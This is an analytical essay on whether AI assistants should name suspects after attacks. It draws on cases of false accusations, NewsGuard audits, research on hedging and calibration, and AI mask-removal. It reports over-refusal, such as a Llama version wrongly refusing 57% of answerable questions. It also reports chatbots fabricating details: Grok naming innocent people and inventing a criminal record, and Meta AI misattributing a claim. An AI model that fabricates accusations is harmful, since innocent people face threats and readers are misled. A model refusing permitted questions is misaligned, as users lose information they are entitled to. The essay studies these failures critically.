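If the odds are 18 to 1 that a name is correct, giving it is justified only if a false accusation does less than 18 times as much harm as a correct name does good. Most people who ask an assistant for a culprit's name are curious and lose very little by waiting until evening, whereas the false accusation forced Hill to leave her home. A correct name does more good when an armed man is on the run and people nearby need to recognize him, but then the police have a strong reason to publish it themselves.

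Real investigations have gone wrong in the same way as the invented one. The ACLU (2026), an American civil liberties group, wrote a letter about an arrest made after someone impersonated account holders in a series of bank frauds in Maryland. It blamed the arrest on a false match by face recognition software and "a lack of follow-up investigation". The follow-up should have supplied the second, independent clue.

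An assistant won't have figures like the 90% and the 1% during a crisis, so it shouldn't give users a percentage. But it can check whether anything supports naming a person besides a resemblance and repeated claims about it, and in Hill's case nothing did.

### Four possible rules

The simplest rule is never to link a private person to a crime or disaster. Software can enforce it without weighing evidence, and it would have protected Mallinson, Cohen, Kharbouch and Hill. But an assistant following it couldn't say who murdered Henry Nowak, even though a court convicted Digwa and newspapers can print his name. Someone who gets no answer will probably look elsewhere, perhaps at the posts that named Hill. The rule would also stop the assistant from telling anyone that Hill was innocent. It's also hard to say who counts as private. Hill wasn't famous, but a bravery nomination had put her photograph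 online, which is how strangers came to use it.

A second option is to wait until officials identify someone. In the Kirk case, that would have meant waiting nearly two days for Robinson's name. Waiting would have prevented the false accusations against Mallinson and Kozak, and both of Grok's British errors. The system itself would need to find the official statement, because people often invent one, as they did with Tripathi and Mallinson.

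If an assistant accepts only official identifications, officials control who it can name, even when the question is about their own conduct. Hampshire police had a good reason to withhold the names in the Nowak case, because officers were receiving death threats. But a police force may also withhold names to avoid embarrassment, and some governments lie about who did the shooting. In such cases, the assistant can't pass on what good reporters discover.

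Withholding names can also hurt innocent people. The police said in their statement that people had misidentified an unrelated officer, but didn't name the officer. Hill complained of "a clear lack of support" from the force in correcting the story. The staff association, rather than the force, cleared her and Parsons by name after Full Fact asked.

An answer can give the correct, officially released name and still be wrong about the person. After a gunman killed two firefighters in Coeur d'Alene, Idaho, in June 2025, the authorities correctly identified the suspect as Wess Roley, who was already dead. Grok then claimed that he had been arrested in 2024 for attacking a woman with a knife. PolitiFact's *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley* reports that a national check of adult records found no criminal history. People want to know more about a person once officials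 have named them, and the system has to check each further claim separately.

Requiring several independent sources instead would let an assistant name someone whom officials won't name, provided that reporters have established the facts for themselves, and it also fits the arithmetic above. But the models that Schuster and colleagues tested were bad at discounting copies, and an assistant with the same weakness could count copied reports as separate sources for Hill's name. Human readers can be misled as well, because two newspapers that each cite an unnamed police official may have spoken to the same one.

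The remaining option is to report that a name is circulating and that nobody has confirmed it. This is accurate, and it helps someone who has already seen the name and wants to know whether to believe it, but it also tells everyone else whom the crowd is accusing. Cohen's accusers used the word "unconfirmed" from the start, and it didn't protect him. The word "unverified" is also too weak once better information exists. In the zoo case, for example, the police told Full Fact that the name was wrong.

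### What a denial does

Denying a false claim does some of the same harm as reporting it. The sentence "Christi Hill was not one of the officers" puts her name next to the arrest, and a reader who skims may remember only the connection. People defending Benjamin Cohen helped spread his name this way.

Yet leaving the name out makes a correction difficult to find. Full Fact kept Hill's and Parsons's names out of the headline of its fact check but printed them directly below. That seems right, because if no correction contains the name "Christi Hill", people who search for it will find only the false posts, as happened at first with the Crabtree hoax.

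Whether a public denial helps depends mostly on how many people have already heard the rumor. When Hill had seen only one or two unpleasant comments, a widely shared correction would have shown her name to far more people than the rumor had reached. By that evening or the next day, a correction could help her much more. Hill posted one on LinkedIn and asked her contacts to share it.

The decision is easier for an assistant in a private chat. If the user has already typed the name, repeating it in a denial doesn't expose it to anyone new. A bot that replies in public may reach people who haven't heard the rumor, and it can often correct the claim without the name, by saying that the police haven't identified the officers and that the photograph comes from an old article about an award.

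### Camden Lee and the New York police

Waiting for official word doesn't prevent a false accusation when the officials are wrong. On September 19, 2024, the New York Police Department posted a surveillance picture of a boy in a hoodie and wrote that he had "discharged a firearm" at a parade in Brooklyn earlier that month, killing one person and wounding four others. The boy was Camden Lee, a 15-year-old who had stopped at the parade with a teammate after football practice. A bullet grazed the teammate, and Lee said the picture was taken just after he had watched his friend leave on a stretcher.

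*A 15-year-old went to a parade in Brooklyn* (Offenhartz, 2025) describes what happened next. Lee's mother called a lawyer straight away, and the family met detectives the following week. According to Lee, his mother and the lawyer, the detectives said he wasn't a suspect. The department took the picture off its X and Instagram accounts but made no announcement. A senior official later urged some newsrooms not to use it, but only off the record, so they couldn't tell readers why it had disappeared. When the police raised the reward for information in December, they left the picture out, but many news outlets ran it again. By February 2025 the department still hadn't publicly withdrawn the accusation.

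The police hadn't published Lee's name, but strangers found his social media accounts from the picture and sent him death threats. His mother moved the family out of the city for a time, and Lee missed weeks of school. An assistant that withholds a person's name but shows their face, or mentions their school and football team, can do the same damage.

Requiring several sources would have helped only if the system had counted just independent ones, because dozens of outlets could have shown the picture while all relying on the police.

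Immediately after the shooting, the department's chief of patrol had described the gunman as a slim man in his 20s in a paint-stained brown shirt and a bandana. Lee was a 15-year-old wearing neither. Early descriptions are often wrong, so the mismatch didn't clear him, but it was a reason to treat the accusation as uncertain. The deleted post was a stronger reason. Before repeating an official accusation, a system can check whether it is still on the official account, and treat a deletion as a reason to wait until it learns more. A deletion doesn't prove innocence, because police might also delete an appeal after arresting the person in it.

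The table applies each rule to three of the people in this section.

| Rule | Christi Hill, whom only social media posts had named | Camden Lee, whom police had accused | Vickrum Digwa, whom a court had convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never name private people | Protected | Protected | Not named |
| Name after an official identification | Protected | Accused | Named |
| Name after several independent sources | Protected if the system recognizes copies | Protected if the system traces the reports to the police | Named |
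| Report that a name is circulating | Name spreads with a warning | Accusation spreads with a warning | Named |

A stricter version of the official rule would require a criminal charge before an assistant names anyone. This would have protected Lee, whom prosecutors never charged. But attackers often die before anyone can charge them, as Neves Valente and Roley did, so an assistant could wait for a charge when the person is alive and accept a formal police identification when the person is dead. It would then have withheld Robinson's name for a while after Utah's governor had announced it on television, which many users would find ridiculous.

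### What journalists and AI developers have written down

Newsrooms faced this choice long before AI companies did. The 2014 *Code of Ethics* of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells reporters to consider "the implications of identifying criminal suspects before they face legal charges" and that "neither speed nor format excuses inaccuracy". Under the first instruction, reporters may name someone before a charge, but they are expected to have a reason.

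That discretion makes more sense for a reporter than for an assistant. A reporter can phone the police, ask the accused person for a comment and consult an editor, while an assistant usually can't contact anyone. An assistant may also give thousands of people the same wrong answer before anyone notices, so it should need stronger grounds than a reporter to name someone.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI committed to "safeguarding individuals’ privacy in their interactions with AI", which fits the person asking a question better than the person it is about. In the same list, OpenAI promised ChatGPT's users "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information", which would support giving them the name of an armed fugitive.

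OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on August 18, 2026, clarified "how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises". This is directly relevant to questions such as "Why did X do it?" The current version dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that this version arranges the guidance around five values, including minimizing harm.

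Some types of guidance bind a model more firmly than others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. Most hard rules forbid conduct that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, or that would break the law. Truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can change. A user who writes "just give me your best guess at who did it" has arguably given one. But a wrong guess may be defamatory and may endanger someone, so a hard rule might apply instead. OpenAI includes worked examples to settle difficult cases, and naming suspects would be a good subject for one.

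In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the October version much like its predecessor and objected that many of its added examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several principles support the same answer. Those examples don't teach a model what to do when the principles conflict, as happens when a name is probably right but not yet officially confirmed.

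Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. Its *Claude’s Constitution*, released in January 2026, mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. It also says that some of the company's specialized models "don’t fully fit this constitution". The limits of such documents matter for news because the product that answers a question may be more than a general model. OpenAI similarly says that its own document describes the model and not the filters, monitoring and other features around it.

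Google turns off AI Overviews for some searches about breaking news, which avoids having to decide whether to name someone, but it didn't do so for the search for Hunter Kozak. Whatever instructions xAI gave Grok after the Kirk shooting didn't stop the bot from naming Hill.

Outsiders can use a company's written rules to tell whether a system malfunctioned or followed policy. If Grok's developer had published a rule that its assistant never volunteers a name that officials haven't released, Hill could have pointed out that Grok's post broke it. But written rules can't show how often a system follows them, and OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" its own.

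### Who brought up the name

The best rule probably depends on whether the name comes from the user or from the system. Someone who asks "Who are the officers in the Nowak video?" hasn't mentioned Hill, and an assistant has no good reason to introduce her. It can answer that the police haven't named them. If officials identify someone, it can check that they haven't withdrawn the name, then give it and credit them. Where officials have a stake, it could also accept a name that at least two newsrooms have independently confirmed, if it can trace how each did so. That exception is risky with current models, and a developer might reasonably leave it out until tests show that a system can recognize when one report copies another.

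Someone who asks "Was it Christi Hill?" needs a different answer, because they could take silence as a yes. On the first day, the assistant could have told them that the police had named no officers and that the only evidence in the posts was an old photograph. After the Police Federation spoke, the assistant could have answered no.

A user can ask an assistant about one name after another and compare the answers. Suppose it replies "there's no evidence of that" to nine names and "I can't discuss this person" to the tenth. The user will conclude that the tenth person is the culprit, when the assistant may only have found many posts on X that mention the name. The assistant should therefore respond to every unconfirmed name in the same way, however many posts it has found, and give a firmer answer only when someone with direct knowledge has identified or cleared the person.

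## Wording what is not known, and correcting it later

An assistant that decides not to name anyone can decline the whole question, or it can explain what the police have and haven't established. In 2024 chatbots often declined questions about the news. They now almost never do, which gets users more correct answers but also more false ones.

### Answering or declining

NewsGuard has measured this change since July 2024. For each audit, its analysts choose ten false claims that are spreading online and ask every chatbot about each claim in three ways. A neutral prompt asks about the claim without suggesting an answer. A leading prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for details. A malicious prompt is meant to make the chatbot produce false content, and sometimes includes instructions for bypassing its safeguards. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, the analysts class each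 answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim and adds only a caution counts as misinformation.

The June 2025 edition of *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reported that six of the 11 chatbots said yes when asked whether flight data showed that China had sent military aid to Iran by cargo plane. The claim had first appeared six days earlier. The flight records showed no such landing and the airline had denied the story, but The Telegraph and an Australian news site had both carried it.

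In the audits' best-known result, from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to none. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the share of answers repeating false claims at just over 28% in January 2026.

Results from the months in between complicate this account. The table adds the first audit, from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, and later ones from NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), Talbot and Olson, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

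| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Did not answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's comparison starts in August 2024, when the share of false answers was unusually low. If it had started a month earlier, the share would have risen from 30% to 35% instead of doubling. The rate also jumped by 15 points between July and August 2025. Each audit covers only ten claims, so a few hard ones can change the result a lot. The decline in non-responses is the more reliable finding because it is much steadier.

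Between the two Augusts, non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17 and debunks by 14. NewsGuard (2025) also reports a "fail rate" that counts both false answers and non-responses as failures, and it fell from 49% to 35%. Counting non-responses as failures makes sense for claims that somebody has already disproved, because the chatbot could have found the correction. It would be wrong for a question about a killer's name two hours after an attack, when nobody can yet confirm or disprove the names in circulation.

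The increase was avoidable. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of Gemini's answers that contained false claims rose from 7% to 17% over the year, but Claude's share stayed the same, even though NewsGuard found that all ten chatbots now answered every prompt.

These rates don't measure how often a chatbot will be wrong for an ordinary user, because every question is about a false claim and two-thirds of the prompts are leading or malicious. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends these prompts on the grounds that real users often have assumptions or an agenda. That is fair, and "Why did X do it?" is a leading prompt. But nobody has shown that real users ask neutral, leading and malicious questions in equal numbers. NewsGuard also sells its data to AI developers as a safeguard, so it has a commercial interest in the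 problem.

Assistants did much better on the ordinary news questions in the test by Suzgun and colleagues. When NPR and NewsGuard left out the malicious prompts and used only neutral and leading ones, chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories. They failed to challenge the story in only 12 of 180 answers, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). About 30 answers fell somewhere in between, so muddled answers were more common than complete failures.

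### What people make of a refusal

Abstention means declining to answer a question, or the part of it that can't yet be answered. People dislike it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants each rated 18 AI responses. Some responses were correct and some were plausible falsehoods, and most participants also saw refusals. Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers. They rated the false ones as less accurate, but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals.

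Explaining a refusal, for example by saying that the system had found too little information, made participants more satisfied with it, but only when refusals were infrequent. Participants rated the answers of a system that declined some questions as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

These were general questions with known answers, and each refusal covered the whole question. Nahar and colleagues didn't test a reply such as "Police have arrested a man but haven't named him", which answers most of what the user wants to know. People would probably mind such a reply much less than a full refusal. If so, an assistant should decline only to name the person, and explain why.

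A system can also refuse to answer too often. Nahar's team cites a test in which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false statements when it answered, but wrongly refused 57% of the questions that had answers. In a crisis, a system like that might not tell people which roads the police had closed.

Developers have a commercial reason to prefer a guess. They train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that people prefer answers that sound certain. Tests can encourage guessing too. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A model would score higher on average by naming the invented man with a 1.8% chance of guilt than by admitting it didn't know. If the test deducted nine points for a wrong name, naming someone would raise the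 average score only when the chance of being right was above 90%.

### How doubt drops out of a rumor

A system can compromise between naming someone outright and declining to name anyone by giving the name with a hedge, wording that signals doubt, such as "possibly" or "unconfirmed". People hedged this way on Twitter for years before chatbots existed. For *Could This Be True?*, Starbird, Spiro and colleagues (2016) read every distinct tweet their searches found about six rumors from the Boston bombing and the 2014 Sydney café siege, and marked the ones that expressed doubt.

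Many of the hedges were what the researchers call shields, which protect the writer if the claim turns out to be false. Some shift responsibility to a source, which may be named ("Boston Police said"), unnamed ("reports state") or only implied ("apparently"). Others express doubt about the claim, either the writer's own ("I think") or a general uncertainty ("could be"). About a third of all the doubtful tweets were leading questions, including one that asked whether Sunil Tripathi was "one of the marathon bombing suspects?" Phrasing the claim as a question gave the writer some protection but still linked Tripathi to the bombing. Starbird's team cites earlier experiments in which listeners treated a leading question as evidence for whatever it assumed.

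About 70% of the early tweets about Tripathi expressed doubt. After the false claim that police had named him on their radio, only 13% did. The number of doubtful tweets went up, but far more people were stating the accusation as fact. Among those who expressed doubt, fewer speculated in their own words, and more used "apparently" or "reportedly" to pass on what they had heard.

The tweets don't show how many people read a hedged claim and repeated it without the hedge, because the false police report gave people a new reason to be certain. But the early hedges didn't protect Tripathi. An assistant that writes "some users believe it may be Tripathi" can't control whether people who repeat the claim keep the word "may".

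The amount of hedging wasn't a good guide to the truth either. Doubt appeared in only 2% of tweets about a false story that a man had planned to propose to his girlfriend at the Boston finish line. It appeared in 23% of tweets about a true report that a hostage in Sydney had contacted a radio host, probably because the host was known for spreading rumors.

The clearest success was an unhedged denial of the kind an assistant can quote. During the Sydney siege, people claimed that federal police were raiding homes in Lakemba, a largely Muslim suburb. The police replied on Twitter that reports of search warrants there were incorrect. After that, Starbird and colleagues found only 39 more tweets supporting the rumor and 10 expressing doubt. The police knew whether they were carrying out raids, and they said exactly which claim was false.

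### What readers do with uncertain wording

Experiments suggest that a simple confidence label has little effect. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong. For some participants, a label, a percentage or a sentence in the answer indicated high or low confidence. These participants rated the high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and the low-confidence ones 3.62.

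Readers therefore rated low-confidence answers only 0.15 points lower, although the low confidence should have worried them. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator they had seen no longer made a measurable difference to their trust. Learning that an answer was wrong cut trust by an average of 1.4 points, and trust fell more when the chatbot had expressed high confidence. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes an assistant, but these results do not make the labels look very effective.

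Part of the problem is that people disagree about what "confidence" means. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right. One assumed that a highly confident system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

Marking uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily help readers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking it word by word made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting its errors. Marking uncertainty in the relations between parts of an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the AI's marks instead of checking for themselves.

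A hedge can help people catch an AI's mistakes when it is attached to the wrong answers and the wording is precise. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 210 people recordings in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place and the AI reported back. For most of the recordings, the people judging them couldn't see which piece the AI had chosen. These people accepted 78% of the wrong moves when the AI gave its usual vague messages. When the messages described the piece precisely and expressed doubt about the wrong moves, they accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

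The researchers knew which moves were wrong and put the hedges there, an advantage no assistant has. When they placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which picked out errors only slightly better than chance, people became more cautious but didn't make better decisions. Hedging every sentence in a news answer would fail for the same reason, since readers couldn't tell a claim the assistant could have checked, such as "police may have arrested a man", from one it couldn't, such as "the man may be Tripathi".

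Where the hedge appears matters too. In the NPR test, Meta AI answered a question about Ukrainian soldiers in France by attributing the false claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The answer included a warning that no government had confirmed the number, but Huo reports that it came only in the sixth paragraph. Someone who read only the first two paragraphs would have seen the false claim attributed to a respectable magazine, without the warning.

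Assistants use at least three kinds of cautious wording. A general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", is the same on every answer, so it can't help a reader decide which answer to doubt. A vague hedge, such as "may be the suspect", applies to a particular claim, but it doesn't explain the doubt, and the accusation remains. A specific statement gives the source, the time and the limit of what is known, for example "At 3:10 p.m. police said they had arrested a man but did not name him". The reader can check that sentence, and anyone who copies it will also copy the time.

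None of these experiments tested specific statements about breaking news. The closest evidence is the puzzle result, in which the precise description and the well-placed hedge worked together. A precise source can also be false, as in Grok's reply about Michael Mallinson, or irrelevant. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they barely supported the answer.

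### Why a fluent answer can hide a weak guess

A well-calibrated system is right about as often as its confidence suggests. If it gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

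In the puzzle study, Poelitz and colleagues first measured confidence using the probabilities the model used to choose its move. These averaged 97%, but the model was right only 53% of the time, an error of 0.44 on a scale where zero is perfect. When the team instead prompted the model to estimate how likely each piece was to be the right one, the error fell to 0.15. The model could therefore produce useful estimates of its own uncertainty, but its ordinary messages rarely expressed that uncertainty. The three models in the study produced clarifying questions for only 3.5% to 16.7% of the instructions.

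A language model can write the same sentence whether one next word was far more probable than the others or only slightly more. Suppose it has written "The suspect is" and gives one name a 40% probability and another 35%. If it picks the first name, the sentence will look the same as if that name had a 99% probability.

A high probability wouldn't make the name safe to repeat either. If ten pages in the search results repeat the same false name, the model may give that name a probability close to 100% because it fits the text. This is the probability that the name comes next in the text, which can be very different from the probability that the man is guilty.

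A model's own hedges are some guide to whether its answer is right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) examined the parts of answers that two open models gave from memory. One of them, Qwen, was right 79.9% of the time when it wrote that it was confident, 41.7% when it wrote "likely" or "I believe", and 28.3% when it wrote "possibly" or "not sure". Most readers, however, would expect something "likely" to be true more than half the time. The larger problem is that Qwen used no such wording in 67% of its answers, and only 58.7% of those were right.

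Training probably makes this worse. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier work in which some models favored decisive answers over hedged ones, and others reported an average confidence of 94% however good or bad their explanations were. It also cites a finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A frightened person asking about a gunman might therefore be told less about what is uncertain than a calm person asking about the weather.

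An assistant answering in the early hours of a crisis should describe its evidence, not its confidence. It can look up whether "Police have not named anyone" is true, but the number in "I'm 70% sure it was him" may mean very little.

### An example from an invented attack

Suppose a man stabs several people at a market in the invented town of Wexcombe at 2 p.m. At 3:10 the police say they have arrested a 34-year-old man at the scene and aren't looking for anyone else. They don't name him, but they promise an update at 6 p.m. By 4 p.m. thousands of posts are accusing Tobin Arkwell, who used to run a stall at the market and looks a little like a man in a blurred video. Someone then asks an assistant, "Who did it?"

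An overconfident answer might be:

> Multiple reports identify the attacker as Tobin Arkwell, a former market trader. Police arrested him at the scene.

The second sentence is more dangerous because it links a real arrest to a name from social media. "Multiple reports" doesn't name a source, and here it means many posts about the same resemblance, which a reader can't tell from the answer.

A developer who wanted to prevent this might train the assistant to be more careful and get:

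> Reports about this tragic event conflict, and details are still emerging. Some people online have suggested that a former trader may be responsible, but they may be wrong. AI can make mistakes, so it's best to check reliable sources.

This answer is nearly useless. It leaves out the arrest, which is what someone near the market most needs to know. It describes the reports as conflicting, although nothing has contradicted the police. It removes Arkwell's name but keeps his old job, so people in Wexcombe may still work out who he is, and anyone else can use the job to search for him. In the last sentence, the assistant tells users to find the police statement, which it should have found for them.

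A specific answer would be:

> Police have not named the attacker. At 3:10 p.m. they said they had arrested a 34-year-old man at the scene and were not looking for anyone else. I found no newer police statement when I checked at 4 p.m. The names circulating online have not come from the police. Police say they will give an update at 6 p.m.

The first sentence answers the question, so even a reader who stops there won't be misled. The answer then gives the useful facts and their sources. It also includes the time of the police statement, 3:10, and the time the assistant last looked for another, 4:00. If the police name someone at 4:20, a person who sees a screenshot of the answer at 5:00 can tell that it may be out of date.

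The answer mentions the rumor without naming Arkwell, which gives people who have seen his name a reason to doubt the rumor. It gives no motive, since nobody has established one. It also tells the user when to ask again, which may make the missing name less frustrating.

This wording is only as reliable as the search behind it. "I found no newer police statement" would be false if the assistant hadn't looked, and a model can invent a time as easily as it can invent a name. The developer can have software check that the police statement exists, that it contains the quoted facts and that the search took place at 4:00, but software can't check "details are still emerging" in the same way.

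### Reaching people who saw the first answer

If the assistant accuses Arkwell at 4 p.m. and police name someone else at 6, it can give the right answer to the next person who asks, but that doesn't help the people who asked at 4. A newspaper can correct the mistaken article at the address where people first read it. An assistant may have written thousands of different answers in private chats, and its developer may not know which ones named Arkwell. The users may never return to those chats, and some will have sent screenshots to friends who have never used the assistant.

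Companies mostly correct answers for later users. After NPR shared its failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google told NPR that it had already updated some of its responses. People who saw the earlier answers don't learn from these changes that anything was wrong. Later users can't count on a fix either, since Full Fact got false answers from chatbots after it had published corrections.

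Some people would still be influenced by the accusation even if they saw the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In one experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, but a later correction said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the correction gave another cause, such as arson.

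Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies of this kind and found that corrections reduced the influence of false information but didn't quite remove it. Corrections worked less well when people had seen the claim repeatedly, when it had come from a credible source and when the correction came late. These conditions fit a name that people see all afternoon and then hear confirmed by an assistant they trust. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original error, which is a good argument for having the assistant correct its own mistakes instead of leaving the job to fact-checkers.

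These experiments didn't use AI answers, and most didn't involve an accusation against a living person in the middle of a crisis. If the results carry over, "It wasn't Arkwell" is a weak correction, because it leaves people with a crime and nobody to blame. "Police have charged another man" is stronger, but an assistant can't say that until it has happened. Until then, the assistant can explain where the mistake came from. "The posts naming him relied on a resemblance in a blurred video" at least replaces the false reason for suspecting him with a true account of the rumor.

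Putting a time in the answer is the easiest protection, and it works without anyone contacting the reader. Readers can see that the answer may be old, but they can't tell from the time that it was wrong, and someone who has already decided that Arkwell is a killer has little reason to look at it. The time has to be in the sentence itself, because a label elsewhere on the screen is easy to crop out.

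To send follow-up corrections, a developer could keep a record of every answer that links a person to an attack, along with the source the assistant used. If the police name somebody else, software could put a correction in each affected chat or notify users who have accounts. The notice might say, "At 4:00 p.m. we wrongly told you that Tobin Arkwell carried out the Wexcombe attack. Police have charged another man." It should repeat Arkwell's name, because a notice that referred only to "an earlier answer" might not clear him.

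Such a system would miss people who weren't logged in and anyone who saw a screenshot. It would also require the developer to keep a sensitive, searchable list of accusations tied to the users who received them. Admitting the error would also lose the company some of its users' trust. Participants in Warren's experiment trusted a chatbot much less after they learned that its answer was wrong, and a company that stays quiet keeps the trust of every user who never finds out.

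A bot that replies in public can at least post its correction in the thread where it made the mistake. But a new reply reaches only the people who return to the thread. After the Boston bombing, false posts far outnumbered corrections. Deleting the original post stops new readers from seeing it there but leaves earlier readers with no explanation. It would be better to replace the post's text with a dated correction, so that links to the accusation lead to the correction. Copies and screenshots would still show the old text.

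## Agents that examine footage, faces and records

In most of the cases so far, an AI system repeated a name that people were already posting. An agent can also pick out a person in a video, search records and report a name that nobody had connected with the event. If the name is wrong, fact-checkers have no earlier rumor or post to debunk. The user sees only a conclusion that looks like the result of an investigation.

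### The invented face in Minneapolis

On January 7, 2026, an officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, 37, as she started to drive away from him and his colleagues in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting, but the officer wore a mask. Users on X uploaded images of him and asked Grok to remove the mask, and it produced a face. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) traced the pictures to frames from one bystander's video. Several versions circulated, including one of the man smiling. A Facebook post with one of the pictures asked people to help identify him and call the Minneapolis police.

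By late that evening, people were sharing the face with the name Steve Grove. Lead Stories' *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent* (2026) quotes a Facebook post from the same day that demanded Grove's prosecution and gave a phone number to call. At least two uninvolved men had that name or a similar one.

One was Steven Grove, a gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, who woke up to find his Facebook pages full of accusations. He told reporters that he had never been to Minnesota, didn't work for ICE, never went by "Steve" and had "20 inches of hair." Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. The other was Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. Misbar (2026) quotes an X account with more than 155,000 followers that connected him and his newspaper to "responsibility and complicity" for the shooting.

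Nobody has clearly established where the name came from. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) states that an image search of the invented face led to the name. But the news story it cites, NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, says only that the name's origin was unclear. Tuquero noticed that the gun shop owner resembles the invented face, which fits the image search explanation but doesn't prove it. If that explanation is right, software supplied both the face and the lead to the name; otherwise, a person supplied the name and Grok's picture made it more convincing.

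Reporters identified the officer without using his face. Federal officials refused to name him, but Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said that a fleeing driver had dragged the same officer with a car the previous June. Her department confirmed that she meant an incident in Bloomington, Minnesota. Fortune (2026) reported that court records from that case name the dragged officer as Jonathan Ross. The Star Tribune and NPR also named him.

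An agent could follow the same trail through court records. Anyone could check each step, and the records were older than the shooting, so the rumor couldn't have influenced them. But the most important step came from the officials who said it was the same officer. Without their statements, a search for injured ICE officers would have produced only a list of people who might have been there.

### Why a sharper picture is not better evidence

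A blurred photograph has lost information that software can't get back. Suppose a camera averages the brightness of four neighboring points into one pixel with a value of 100. The four points might all have been 100, or 40, 160, 40 and 160, and many other combinations give the same average. Enhancement software picks a combination that looks like the faces in its training data. A mask is worse than a blur because no light from the mouth or chin reached the camera.

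Researchers who build these tools acknowledge the problem. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) calls sharpening "inherently ill-posed", meaning the picture doesn't determine a single answer. *HDRFace* (2026) shows that its own method sometimes shifts the shape of the eyes and invents details of teeth and earrings, all of which people might use to tell one person from another.

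Cooper and Farid measured how well mask removal works. They deleted the lower half of 400 photographed faces and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to complete them; Grok completed 80. Face recognition software then compared each result with the original on a scale from −1 to 1. Two real photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of two different people scored 0.04. The completed faces averaged 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Grok and 0.52 for Gemini. They resembled the right person more than a stranger would, presumably because the eyes and forehead were real, but much less than another photograph of that person would.

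The second test was closer to the Minneapolis case. ChatGPT and Gemini removed the medical masks from photographs of 91 US senators, and the software compared the results with the senators' official portraits. The software declares a match when the score is above a cutoff. Raising the cutoff produces fewer matches with strangers but misses more of the right people. The figures in the middle column below come from simple arithmetic, on the assumption that an invented face matches strangers no more often than a real one does.

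| Chance that two strangers match | Strangers expected to match in a search of a million faces | Unmasked senators who failed to match their own portrait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 28.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 52.3% |

With ordinary photographs, the software missed the right person less than 0.01% of the time, even at the strictest cutoff. With photographs that AI had unmasked, it would either return the right person along with thousands of strangers or miss that person about half the time. Testing on senators may have made the tools look better than they are, since the models had probably seen many pictures of the senators in training. Repeating the request doesn't help much. When ChatGPT unmasked one photograph of a senator 100 times, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54.

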